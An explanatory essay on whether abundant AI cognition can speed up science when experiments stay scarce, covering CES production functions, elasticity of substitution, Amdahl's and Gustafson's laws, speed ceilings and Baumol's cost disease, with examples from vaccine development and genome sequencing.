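# Thinking and experiment as complements in research: how far can abundant AI cognition speed up science?

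## What does it mean for thinking and experiments to be complements?

Research takes both thinking and experiments. The thinking, or cognitive labour, includes generating ideas, designing experiments and analysing results, and people or AI systems can do it. The experimental inputs are equipment, materials, subjects, facilities and the running of the experiments themselves. In AI research, experiments run on computers, so the main experimental input is computing power, or experimental compute. AI makes cognitive labour cheaper and more plentiful, but it does not by itself supply more telescopes, mice or chips. How much AI can speed up science therefore depends heavily on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Roughly speaking, the two inputs are substitutes if extra thinking makes up for the shortage well, and complements if it does so poorly.

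If a laboratory has 100 hours of bench time a week and no way of getting more, five scientists get 20 hours each. A sixth is probably worth hiring, because someone can then check designs before they go to the bench and analyse last month's results properly. With fifty scientists, each gets two hours a week, and most of them spend their days planning experiments that will never be run. The laboratory may have stopped getting faster by then, or fifty people may choose experiments so much better than five that each bench hour yields several times as much.

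Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the same two possibilities for AI research. More labour might substitute for more experiments if researchers design and select experiments more carefully and run small trials before expensive ones. Sceptics answer that ideas eventually have to go through large tests that use a lot of compute. Both views are plausible, and choosing between them requires a measure of how much experiment a given amount of thinking can replace.

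### The research production function

Economists describe research with a formula that gives the rate of discovery from the inputs to research and the existing stock of knowledge. Whitfill and Wu's version, with the letters changed slightly, is

Ȧ = θ · A^φ · F(E, L)^λ

Here A is the stock of knowledge (in their case, the quality of AI algorithms) and Ȧ is the speed at which it grows. E is experimental inputs, L is cognitive labour, and the function F combines them into a single quantity of research effort. The constant θ only sets the scale. The exponent λ is at most one, to allow for duplicated effort when many people work in parallel.

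The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the next one. If φ equals one, a constant research effort improves A by the same percentage every year. If φ is below one, the same effort improves A by a smaller percentage each year. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence for this. It divides the growth of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by the effective number of researchers. American research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41. In semiconductors, keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

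How to read these figures depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues count percentage improvements, and they concede that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, count patents, and find that average patents per unit of research input are increasing. In their data, the growth that firms achieve, controlling for growth in their patents, has declined. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, raise a different problem. If a formula leaves out equipment, the effects of an equipment shortage will look like ideas getting harder to find. They conclude that ideas are not harder to find as such, but that the research capital needed to find them is scarce.

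The argument over φ is separate from the argument over F, though the two are easy to confuse. If cognitive labour became abundant overnight, the stock of knowledge would be the same the next morning, so the A^φ term would not change, and the immediate change in pace would come entirely from F and λ. The value of φ would then determine whether that pace lasts as discoveries accumulate. Someone could therefore believe that ideas are getting much harder to find and still think that fifty scientists would make excellent use of the bench time of five.

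### The CES function

For F, most of this literature uses a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES function:

Y = [αE^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research effort, and α is a weight between zero and one that sets how much experimental inputs matter relative to cognitive labour. Doubling both inputs doubles Y, which economists call constant returns to scale. Nearly everything in dispute depends on ρ, the substitution parameter.

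Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ, using σ = 1/(1−ρ), or equivalently ρ = (σ−1)/σ. A ρ of −1 gives a σ of one half, a ρ of zero gives one, and a ρ of one half gives two.

The elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by one percent. Suppose scientists' salaries rise by 10 percent relative to the price of a bench hour, in a laboratory that can freely buy both. It will shift towards more bench time per scientist. With σ at one half it raises that ratio by about 5 percent, because bench hours do a poor job of replacing people. With σ at two it raises the ratio by about 21 percent. If w is the salary and p the price of experimental inputs, the cheapest combination satisfies

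E/L = [(α/(1−α)) · (w/p)]^σ

This is also how researchers can estimate σ: they look at how the ratio of inputs moved when the ratio of prices moved.

Economists call two inputs complements, or more precisely gross complements, when σ is below one, and substitutes when σ is above one. In the looser everyday sense, two things are complements if having more of one makes the other more useful. Besiroglu gives a typical example in *The Great Inflection?* (2023), his debate with Clancy on AI and growth, when he says that an AI that designs products is much more useful when somebody can quickly build working prototypes. That is surely right, but it does not show that σ is below one, because in any CES function short of perfect substitution, more of one input raises the value of an extra unit of the other. Trammell and Korinek make the general version of this point about capital and labour in *Economic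 Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), where they write that even when the two are gross substitutes, plentiful capital complements labour "however slightly". The many examples of good thinkers benefiting from good equipment therefore do not show whether σ is above or below one.

Three values of σ serve as landmarks.

When σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions. Imagine a toxicology unit in which every animal study takes one study slot and one scientist to design and interpret it. With ten slots and ten scientists, the eleventh scientist adds nothing at all. (Here ρ has gone to minus infinity, and output depends only on whichever input is scarcer.)

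When σ is one, the CES formula is undefined because ρ is zero and the formula divides by it, but as ρ approaches zero the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = E^α · L^(1−α). If chemists are looking for a catalyst, and trial reactions and thought have equal weights, they can get the same result from half as many reactions with twice as much thought, from a quarter as many with four times as much, and from an eighth as many with eight times as much. More thought can always replace some of the remaining experiments, though each reaction saved takes more thought than the last.

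When σ is infinite and ρ is one, the inputs are perfect substitutes. A team that needs the properties of a thousand molecules might measure them or calculate them from theory. If a calculation is always as good as a measurement, and always takes the same amount of work, the team could close the laboratory and replace every measurement with a calculation.

The table below shows research effort, as a multiple of its starting level, as cognitive labour grows and experimental inputs stay fixed. Both inputs start at one and have equal weights (α = 1/2).

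| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the cognitive labour | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10.0 |
| σ = 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30.3 |
| σ infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.50 | 5.50 | 50.5 |

Leaving the first row aside, the value of σ makes little difference when cognitive labour doubles, but a large difference when it increases a hundredfold. After a hundredfold increase with σ at one half, the laboratory is already close to its speed ceiling, the highest multiple of today's pace it can reach however much thinking it adds. When σ is one or more, there is no ceiling.

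An elasticity is specific to a pair of inputs, and papers that use the same formula often apply it to different pairs. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, the inputs are labour and effective compute, which performs the research tasks that AI has become able to do. The model's calibration sets σ at 0.61, and as long as AI can do only some of the tasks, labour limits research even if effective compute becomes abundant. That elasticity describes how AI work combines with researchers' work, so applying it to thinking and bench time would require a further argument.

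### What a laboratory's spending reveals

An input's cost share is the fraction of research spending that goes to it. Under certain conditions, this share equals the input's output elasticity, which is the percentage gain in output from one percent more of the input. Cost shares are useful because output elasticities are much harder to observe.

The reasoning goes as follows. A laboratory that keeps its costs to a minimum will spend until the last dollar on scientists adds exactly as much research as the last dollar on equipment. Otherwise it could move a dollar from one to the other and come out ahead. Say it spends 70 cents of every dollar on scientists and 30 on equipment. Buying one percent more of both costs one percent more and, given constant returns, produces one percent more research. Since a marginal dollar buys the same amount of research wherever it goes, the gain divides in the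 same way as the spending, so that 0.7 of that one percent comes from the additional scientists and 0.3 from the equipment. One percent more scientists alone would therefore raise output by about 0.7 percent. In symbols,

wL / (wL + pE) = (∂Y/∂L) · (L/Y)

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this shortcut. In American data, labour accounts for around 70 percent of research and development spending, so the paper suggests an exponent of 0.7 on cognitive labour in a Cobb-Douglas function. On that assumption, ten times as much thinking gives about five times as much research effort. But from the 70 percent figure alone, we can infer only the effect of one percent more labour. A CES function with the same starting share and a σ of one half fits the figure equally well, and under it ten times as much thinking gives only 2.7 times as much research effort.

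The two functions differ in how the shares change as the inputs grow. In a Cobb-Douglas function, the cost share of cognitive labour is 1−α whatever the ratio of inputs. In the CES function, the output elasticity of cognitive labour is (1−α)(L/Y)^ρ. When ρ is below zero, this elasticity falls as labour becomes plentiful relative to output, so a further 1% increase in labour raises output by a smaller percentage. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also assumes a Cobb-Douglas function, for computing power and scientists, and acknowledges that the assumption is important because computing power grows faster than the number of scientists in its model. It notes that if scientists were harder to replace than the function implies, the best plan might involve investing more in them.

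The 0.7 figure for thinking may also be wrong even at today's ratio of inputs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself warns that cognitive labour is not the same as human labour. A technician's salary counts as labour even if the technician spends the day pipetting, which is part of running experiments, so the salary share probably overstates the share of thought. The laboratory with 100 bench hours also couldn't choose its inputs freely. If its university charges only a token fee for the bench, experiments will be a tiny part of its budget, even though one more bench hour might be worth more than another scientist.

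### Two traditions in growth theory

Growth economists have modelled research since the 1990s, but they have mostly avoided the question of what σ is for research by working with one input at a time.

Older growth models typically assume that discoveries depend only on researchers' skill and existing knowledge. In Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), the rate of new designs is proportional to the number of skilled people in research multiplied by the stock of existing designs, so doubling the number of people doubles the rate. "Labor and capital do not enter at all," Romer writes. Labour in that model means physical skills such as eye-hand coordination, so the model leaves out technicians' manual work as well as equipment such as microscopes. Romer calls the specification extreme and says that such exclusions are largely for analytical convenience. They did little harm to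 Romer's purpose, which was to explain how an economy can keep growing. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified the model because the history of industrialised countries contradicted its prediction that a larger research effort brings faster growth, but kept researchers and existing knowledge as the only inputs to discovery.

The alternative is the "lab equipment" specification, which goes back to Luis Rivera-Batiz and Romer in 1991. In it, the rate of discovery depends on the flow of research spending, which includes equipment such as microscopes, but only as part of a single total. Bloom and colleagues similarly measure research effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wage of highly educated workers, which converts the cost of instruments into an equivalent number of researchers.

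Neither specification can show what happens when thinking becomes abundant but equipment does not. The first leaves out equipment, so a shortage of it can never slow research. The second includes a research budget but has no way to increase the thinking it buys while holding equipment fixed. As Growiec and colleagues point out, modern research relies on a stock of capital built up over years, from researchers' computers to the Very Large Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider, and both approaches leave out its separate role. Adding that capital in a Cobb-Douglas function is a start, but it assumes that σ is one instead of estimating it from data.

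### The dispute

In The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly used "thinkism" to name the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He objected that experiments on living things take calendar time. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed that people instead ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and what else becomes limiting once intelligence is plentiful. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei is much more optimistic than Kelly, but the two are not at opposite ends of the table above. Kelly grants that a very capable AI would speed up science, and Amodei expects other factors to hold intelligence back heavily at first. They disagree about how much thinking can get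 out of the experiments already available, and how soon it can find ways to run more experiments or do without them.

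## How much faster can research go if only the thinking speeds up?

Suppose a team spends one year of a two-year project thinking and the other running experiments. If AI does the thinking ten times as fast, that part takes about five weeks and the experiments still take a year, so the project goes 1.8 times as fast. If AI does the thinking a hundred times as fast, the team saves roughly another month and the speed-up reaches 1.98. However fast the thinking gets, the speed-up can't exceed 2, because the experiments still take a year.

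### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers know this calculation as Amdahl's law. Let p be the share of the original time that goes to the part that speeds up, and s the factor by which it speeds up. If the original project takes one unit of time, the new one takes 1−p for the unchanged part plus p/s for the rest. Dividing the old time by the new gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1−p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1−p). In the two-year project, p is one half, so the limit is two.

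The law takes its name from Gene Amdahl, an IBM computer designer who doubted that engineers could get large gains by connecting many processors. Amdahl (1967) used no equations. About 40 percent of the instructions that computers executed went on "housekeeping", or managing data, and this work apparently had to happen in sequence. A specialised machine might halve the housekeeping but would hardly cut it to a third. Amdahl concluded that this overhead alone would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. (Halving 40 percent leaves 20 percent, and 1/0.2 is five.)

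*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius et al., 2025) does similar arithmetic for a hypothetical three-year biomedical project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical experiments. Thinking a hundred times as fast cuts the project to 12.2 months, a speedup of about three times. The eight senior researchers surveyed for the paper put the cognitive share of their own projects at 73 percent, which would raise the maximum speedup from 3 to 3.7.

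But 73 percent is probably too high a value for p. The study counts everything except running experiments as cognitive, including ethics approval and publication, and much of that time is waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues themselves cite 17 weeks for peer review, though a reviewer spends only about six hours on each review. A faster thinker can shorten those six hours. The rest of the time, the paper is mostly waiting for someone to get to it, and removing that wait would require journals to change their procedures, perhaps by using AI reviewers.

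### Gustafson's reply

In the 1980s a group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors and got speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021. Serial work made up 0.4 to 0.8 percent of these programs, for which Amdahl's formula gives a limit of only about 110 to 200. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, explained that in practice people with a thousand processors run a larger simulation rather than the same small one. They make the grid finer or add time steps until the run takes as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel work grows with the machine, while start-up and other serial work stays about the same.

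So hold the running time at one unit instead of holding the problem fixed. On a machine with N processors, the run spends 1−p on serial work and p on parallel work. A single processor would need N times as long for the parallel part, which gives

scaled speed-up = (1−p) + pN

With p at one half and N at 100, this comes to 50.5, where Amdahl's formula gives 1.98.

In science, Gustafson's reply would mean that the team still takes two years. It spends one year on experiments, as before, and does a hundred years' worth of thinking in the other. It might model every protein in a cell instead of one, or work out the consequences of a hundred rival theories. These are different and larger questions, and answering them doesn't shorten the time it takes to find out whether a particular drug works.

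The figure of 50.5 also measures work, which is not quite the same as discovery. A finer grid may well improve a simulation, but the hundredth theory about the same data is probably worth less than the first. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) takes a similarly modest view of Gustafson's law for AI agents, that it lets them get through more routine problems in the same time. In Liang's model, the slow part is human judgement on decisions the agent cannot predict, and laboratory time is extra.

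The two formulas seem to contradict each other, partly because they measure p, the parallel share of running time, on different machines. Amdahl measures it on the old, slow machine, and Gustafson on the new, fast one. Suppose an enlarged problem spends half its time on parallel work when it runs on 100 processors. On one processor, the same problem would spend about 99 percent of its time on that work. Putting that share into Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 50.5, the same as Gustafson's formula gives. The formulas agree about any given piece of work, but Gustafson disputed the assumption that people would keep choosing the same piece of work.

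Amdahl's p is the share of time that thinking took before AI sped it up, so measuring it in a laboratory that already uses AI gives too low a figure. In the two-year project, once thinking is a hundred times as fast, it takes up only 1 percent of the shortened schedule. Anyone who used that 1 percent as p would conclude that AI had barely helped, when it had nearly doubled the pace.

### Both laws as cases of the CES function

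Keep experimental inputs at one and multiply cognitive labour by N. The CES function becomes

Y = [α + (1−α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If p stands for 1−α, the weight on thinking, the function becomes 1/((1−p) + p/N) when ρ is −1, which is Amdahl's formula. When ρ is 1, it becomes (1−p) + pN, which is Gustafson's. This is why the two-year project's numbers match the rows for σ = 1/2 and σ = ∞ in the earlier table.

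Using Amdahl's law to argue that experiments will hold AI back assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiment, is one half. Replying with Gustafson's law assumes that the two are perfect substitutes. Both assumptions may be reasonable for particular computer programs, but neither Amdahl nor Gustafson measured laboratory research.

Amdahl's formula corresponds to σ of one half only when the quantities of both inputs are given. A researcher who divides the week between thinking and bench work can move hours from one to the other. If each result needs fixed amounts of both (σ = 0) and AI speeds up the thinking, the researcher can spend some of the saved hours at the bench, and output rises by exactly the amount Amdahl's formula gives. But researchers can't turn saved thinking time into telescope time or chips. When equipment is the scarce input and the quantities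 are given, σ = 0 would mean no gain.

The choice of formula matters even for modest speed-ups, as a recent estimate for AI research shows. Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its overall research and development by "well short of" two times. In a July 2026 analysis, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, pointed out that Anthropic's researchers could still be more than twice as productive, because progress also depends on compute. METR guesses that overall progress would double when researchers become about 3.5 times as productive. With equal weights on researchers and compute, that productivity gain would speed up progress only 1.6 times under Amdahl's formula and 1.9 times under a Cobb-Douglas function. So the guess requires either a σ above one or a larger weight on researchers.

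### The speed ceiling

If ρ is below zero, N^ρ shrinks towards zero as cognitive labour grows. Only the term for experimental inputs remains, and research effort approaches

speed ceiling = α^(1/ρ)

In terms of σ, this is (1/α)^(σ/(1−σ)). If laboratories spend their money efficiently, α is the cost share of experimental inputs today, so the American labour share of about 70 percent would put α near 0.3. The last column of the table below shows how many times today's amount of thinking is needed to reach half the ceiling.

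| σ | ρ | Ceiling, α = 0.5 | Ceiling, α = 0.3 | Thinking needed for half the ceiling, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 3.3 | 1 (already there) |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 16 | 123 | 780 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 512 | about 51,000 | 7.4 billion |

With equal weights, increasing σ from just 0.8 to 0.9 raises the ceiling from 16 to 512. The initial share, α, also matters a great deal. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the same ceiling for AI research, which it calls "max speed", but keeps α at 0.5 throughout and describes it as less important. At σ of 0.8, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.3 makes the ceiling almost eight times as high, a bigger change than raising σ from 0.7 to 0.8 at equal weights.

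A high ceiling may also be irrelevant in practice. With σ at 0.9, it would take more than seven billion times today's thinking to get halfway to the ceiling of 512. With ten times today's thinking, the speed-up is 2.9 if σ is 0.9 and 2.4 if σ is 0.7. Two people who disagree widely about the ceiling could therefore make fairly similar forecasts for the next few years.

The ceilings in the table apply to research effort. If parallel work involves duplication, so that λ in the research production function is below one, the ceiling on the rate of discovery is lower. For instance, if λ is one half, a ceiling of 16 on effort becomes a ceiling of 4 on the rate of discovery. The table also holds experimental inputs fixed. Doubling them doubles the ceiling on effort, so the ceiling depends heavily on whether AI can help produce more laboratories and chips.

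Some AI researchers have guessed at speedups in the lower part of this range. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews, gives an overall estimate that abundant cognitive labour might make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with experiments the likely bottleneck. If those figures are ceilings and α is one half, they correspond to σ between 0.5 and about 0.8. They are opinions about a situation nobody has seen, and whether ceilings this low are believable is a separate dispute.

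### Shortages of equipment and shortages of time

When equipment limits research, a laboratory can spend money to get more of it. The laboratory with 100 bench hours a week, for example, can build a second bench. But money can't shorten the time that some other experiments take. In the three-year project that Hebenstreit and colleagues describe, biological processes such as cell growth take up 3 of the 12 months of physical work. If thinking goes 100 times as fast and the rest of the physical work goes 25 times as fast, the project takes 3.6 months, and the share of time spent on biological processes rises from 8 percent to 83 percent.

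Money can still help if it reduces the number of rounds. If a team needs four three-month experiments, and each design depends on the previous result, the work takes a year. A richer team could run all the plausible second experiments alongside the first and discard most of the results. That would save three months, though each experiment would still take just as long.

Covid vaccine development shows both sorts of limit. According to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine sequence two days after China shared the genome of the virus in January 2020. The first volunteer received a dose 63 days later, and US regulators authorised the vaccine that December. An AI that designed the sequence instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months, although years of earlier work on this type of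 vaccine had made the quick design possible.

The American government committed about $13 billion to speeding up the remaining steps for Moderna and other companies. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's auditing agency, describes how companies began large trials before small ones had finished, and ran some animal studies alongside human trials instead of before them. They also started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. One company took three weeks to review its mid-stage trial data before starting the final trial, which would normally take it six months. But volunteers still had to wait 21 or 28 days between doses of the first two authorised vaccines, and researchers then followed them for a median of two months.

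Much of the usual waiting therefore came from procedure and caution about money. The same is probably true of many delays that Blekhman lists in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, which applies Amdahl's law to research. These include legal agreements between universities, approvals for protected genomic data and visas for trainees. Blekhman is right that faster thinking alone does little to shorten them, but institutions could do so with or without AI, so they are a different kind of limit from the growth rate of a cell.

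### Where research differs from a computer program

Both laws describe how fast a machine can run a program whose steps are fixed. But researchers can reorder their steps, as the vaccine companies did, and sometimes drop one because someone has a better idea.

In the 1990s, for example, the Human Genome Project was copying the genome in large overlapping pieces, called clones, kept in bacteria. Laboratories had to map how the clones fitted together and then sequence them one at a time. Weber and Myers (1997), in *Human Whole-Genome Shotgun Sequencing*, proposed breaking the whole genome into random fragments, reading both ends of each, and using computers to work out the order. Laboratories would then not have to prepare, map and track tens of thousands of large clones. At $130 million a year, they estimated, three years of funding would pay for the sequencing and leave $90 million for software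 and assembly, while the existing method would need seven years.

An analyst who applied Amdahl's law to the old procedure would have found that mapping limited the gains from faster computing. The new plan replaced the laboratory work of mapping clones with computation, but it relied on much more sequencing, which machines could do cheaply. It called for at least 30 billion letters of raw sequence, enough to cover the genome ten times over.

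Other geneticists disagreed with the plan, and *Against a Whole-Genome Shotgun* argued against it in detail. Celera Genomics went ahead anyway. Weitzman reported in *The Celera paper* that the company had sequenced the genome in nine months with 300 machines, but had combined its own data with public data. Leaders of the public project then questioned whether the shotgun method had produced Celera's draft, as Weitzman recounted in *Shotgun strategies*. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (2004) later presented an assembly built from 27 million Celera reads and checked it against the nearly complete sequence. The episode is good evidence that a better idea can remove a laboratory step, but it is hard to tell how much time the idea saved, because Celera also had the public data and a very large number of machines.

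*Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a contribution to an online debate about AI forecasts, accepts that choosing experiments very well can partly make up for running them slowly. But it argues that the slowest step can still hold back a complex process, since "a chain can’t be as strong as its strongest link". This applies to any single route to a result, but researchers often have several, and as Forethought argues for AI research, only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. Some questions, though, leave little choice of route. Learning what a treatment does after three months takes three months, unless an early sign reliably predicts the outcome, and establishing that the sign is reliable would itself take at least three months.

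## Why do the steps that AI cannot do come to dominate?

Developing a drug takes dozens of steps. Researchers choose a target, work out the shape of a protein, design molecules, make them, test them in cells and animals, and fill in many forms. AI may become extremely good at some of these steps long before it can do the others. How much this speeds up the project depends on how the steps combine, which economists mostly analyze using an idea from the 1960s about musicians' pay.

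### Baumol's cost disease

ArtsJournal's *Economist William Baumol* recounts that four musicians took as long to play a string quartet in 1965 as in 1865, but the musicians of 1965 earned far more. To explain this, Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into a "progressive" part, where output per worker keeps rising, and a part where it hardly rises. Factories can pay more each decade because each worker makes more. Orchestras also have to raise pay to keep their players, even though the players produce no more music than before. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to radios. If radios are a poor substitute for concerts (σ below one), a growing share of spending goes to concerts, and the growth rate of the whole economy falls towards that of its slow part. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

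Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied the argument to research in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treat AI as the latest stage of a long process in which machines take over tasks from people, in producing both goods and ideas. When tasks are complements (σ below one), they write, growth may depend less on what we are good at than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Automation still helps, because the same number of people can concentrate on fewer tasks. But growth need not take off even when machines do nearly all the tasks, as long as people still have to do the rest. If AI could do every task in both research and ordinary production, growth could explode.

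### Research as a range of tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out what this means for a laboratory or research programme with a fixed budget. (Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whose 1995 growth model came up earlier, are the two Joneses of the 2017 paper.) The laboratory might want to improve survival from a heart condition or the productivity of a factory. Its research effort is

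Y = [∫₀¹ r(j)^ρ dj]^(1/ρ)

where r(j) is the amount of task j that it carries out, and ρ, which Jones writes as θ, is below zero. This is the CES function again, with a whole range of tasks in place of two inputs.

Machines, which include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do some share of the tasks. People can do every task, so the laboratory uses a machine only where it is cheaper. Machines may be slightly better than people at one task and a million times better at another. Jones combines these advantages into an average that gives more weight to the tasks machines do worst.

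Suppose one unit of task j costs c(j), whether a person or a machine does it. If the laboratory divides its budget D in the best way, Jones's main result, rewritten in terms of σ, is

Y = D / [∫₀¹ c(j)^(1−σ) dj]^(1/(1−σ))

The integral is a kind of overall price of research, so better machines help by making some of its terms smaller.

The effect of a small improvement in machines depends on their share of research spending, as it did for scientists and equipment. If machines become one percent more productive, progress initially speeds up by one percent multiplied by that share. But as machines improve, a smaller share of the budget goes to the tasks they do, so the next one percent improvement speeds up progress by less.

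### What happens when half the tasks become free

Suppose every task costs the same at first, with machines doing half of them and people the other half. If machines then become infinitely productive, half of the terms in the integral fall to zero. The integral halves, and progress per dollar rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1−σ)). Progress is then four times as fast if ρ is −1 (σ = 0.5), but only twice as fast with fixed proportions (σ = 0).

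Much of this gain comes from redirecting money. The laboratory used to spend half its budget on tasks that are now free. It now spends that money on the remaining tasks, so it does twice as much of each. With fixed proportions, this accounts for the whole gain. With ρ at −1, unlimited amounts of the free tasks also make up for some of the shortage of the others, which adds another doubling.

The table shows what happens on the way to these limits.

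| Productivity of machines at half the tasks | Machine share of spending, ρ = −1 | Progress per dollar, ρ = −1 | Progress per dollar, fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 24% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 9% | 3.3 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 times | 3% | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Infinite | 0% | 4 | 2 |

The last column is the same as Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking. In the column for ρ = −1, machines 100 times as productive deliver most of what infinitely productive ones would. By then the other tasks take 91 percent of the budget. A further one percent improvement in the machines adds only about 0.09 percent more progress, compared with 0.91 percent for the same improvement in the other tasks.

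With equal weights and σ at one half, the speed ceiling in the earlier table was 2 because experimental inputs stayed fixed. The ceiling rises to 4 under Jones's assumption that the laboratory can buy more of whatever it lacks at today's prices. The justification is that research is only about 3 percent of the economy, so it hardly affects prices. That seems reasonable for electricity or office space, but less so for electron microscopes, which few people outside research want. If every laboratory tried to double its microscope time in the same year, the price would rise and the gain would be closer to 2 for a while.

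### How much depends on what is left

When AI makes some tasks free, the limit depends only on σ and on u, the share of today's spending that goes to all the other tasks:

limit on progress per dollar = (1/u)^(1/(1−σ))

Benjamin Jones assumes that labour makes up two thirds of research spending, and mostly sets σ at one half. The first four rows below are his calibrations, and the last two apply the same formula to cases closer to the question of abundant thinking.

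| What becomes infinitely productive | Spending on other tasks (u) | Limit, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-labour inputs | 83% | 1.44 |
| All non-labour inputs | 67% | 2.25 |
| All non-labour inputs and a quarter of human tasks | 50% | 4 |
| All non-labour inputs and 90% of human tasks | 7% | 225 |
| Half of the non-labour inputs and 90% of human tasks | 23% | 18 |
| All human tasks, but no non-labour inputs | 33% | 9 |

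The figure of 225 requires infinitely productive microscopes, buildings and chemicals as well as infinitely productive AI. If half of the non-labour inputs stay as they are, the limit falls to 18. If AI does everything that people now do in research but equipment and materials are no better than today's, the limit is 9, or 3 for a laboratory that can't buy any more of them. Jones similarly argues that extreme intelligence might multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics, where nearly all the tasks are cognitive, but do much less in particle physics.

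A tenfold acceleration, which Jones uses as a definition of transformative AI, requires machines to take over roughly half of today's human tasks, even if they are infinitely good at everything they do. If they take over 60 percent, average machine productivity must rise a hundredfold, and if they take over 80 percent, a tenfold rise is enough. So beyond the halfway point, automating more tasks is a fairly good substitute for making AI smarter. But a machine that does a task at the same cost as a person adds nothing. If today's machines were only just worth using, giving all the remaining tasks to equally mediocre machines would not speed up research at all.

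All of these limits depend heavily on σ. Jones takes ρ of about −1 from a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found ρ below zero in all of them. But the study varied the people on research teams, not the machines. Jones replies that the same principles apply, which is true of the method, but the estimate measures how well a strong colleague makes up for a weak one. There is no particular reason an AI should make up for a missing centrifuge to the same extent.

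Jones also notes that a computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up to match. Jones says this "strongly points" to strong bottlenecks. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the small effect may simply mean that inverting matrices was a small part of research. If it were 1 percent of research spending and σ were exactly one, with no ceiling on the speedup, a billionfold improvement would still speed up research by only 23 percent.

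### Double bottlenecks

Faster research in some fields does not translate directly into faster growth, because people consume many different things. Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck", in which hard tasks hold back each research project and fields with slow progress then hold back the economy. Health works in much the same way, since someone cured of cancer can still get dementia.

To see how large the effect might be, suppose AI raises productivity growth from 1 to 10 percent a year in industries that make up half of spending, and the other half stays at 1 percent. Overall growth is 5.5 percent in the first year. But the fast industries' products keep getting cheaper, and if σ between the two kinds of product is one half, their share of spending falls to about 10 percent after fifty years. Overall growth is then below 2 percent, although the fast industries are improving as quickly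 as ever. (Research budgets may also shift towards the slow fields, which would soften this.)

Even so, a much smaller acceleration would matter a great deal in the long run. Jones points out that if productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times their starting level.

### Weak links in the past and future economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) apply similar reasoning to the American economy as a whole. They call the hard tasks "weak links" and set σ between tasks at 0.3. They estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Over that time, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

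They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. The economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth. Machines would have become so cheap at their fixed set of tasks that almost none of the economy's income would have gone to them, and improving them further would have made hardly any difference. In reality, capital's share of income was 42 percent in 2023, because machines kept taking over new tasks.

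This estimate shows the cost disease over seventy years, but it is fragile. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks machines did in each decade. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth. In an earlier draft, they called ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The estimate also uses a value of σ from studies of capital and labour across the economy, and nobody estimated σ for research.

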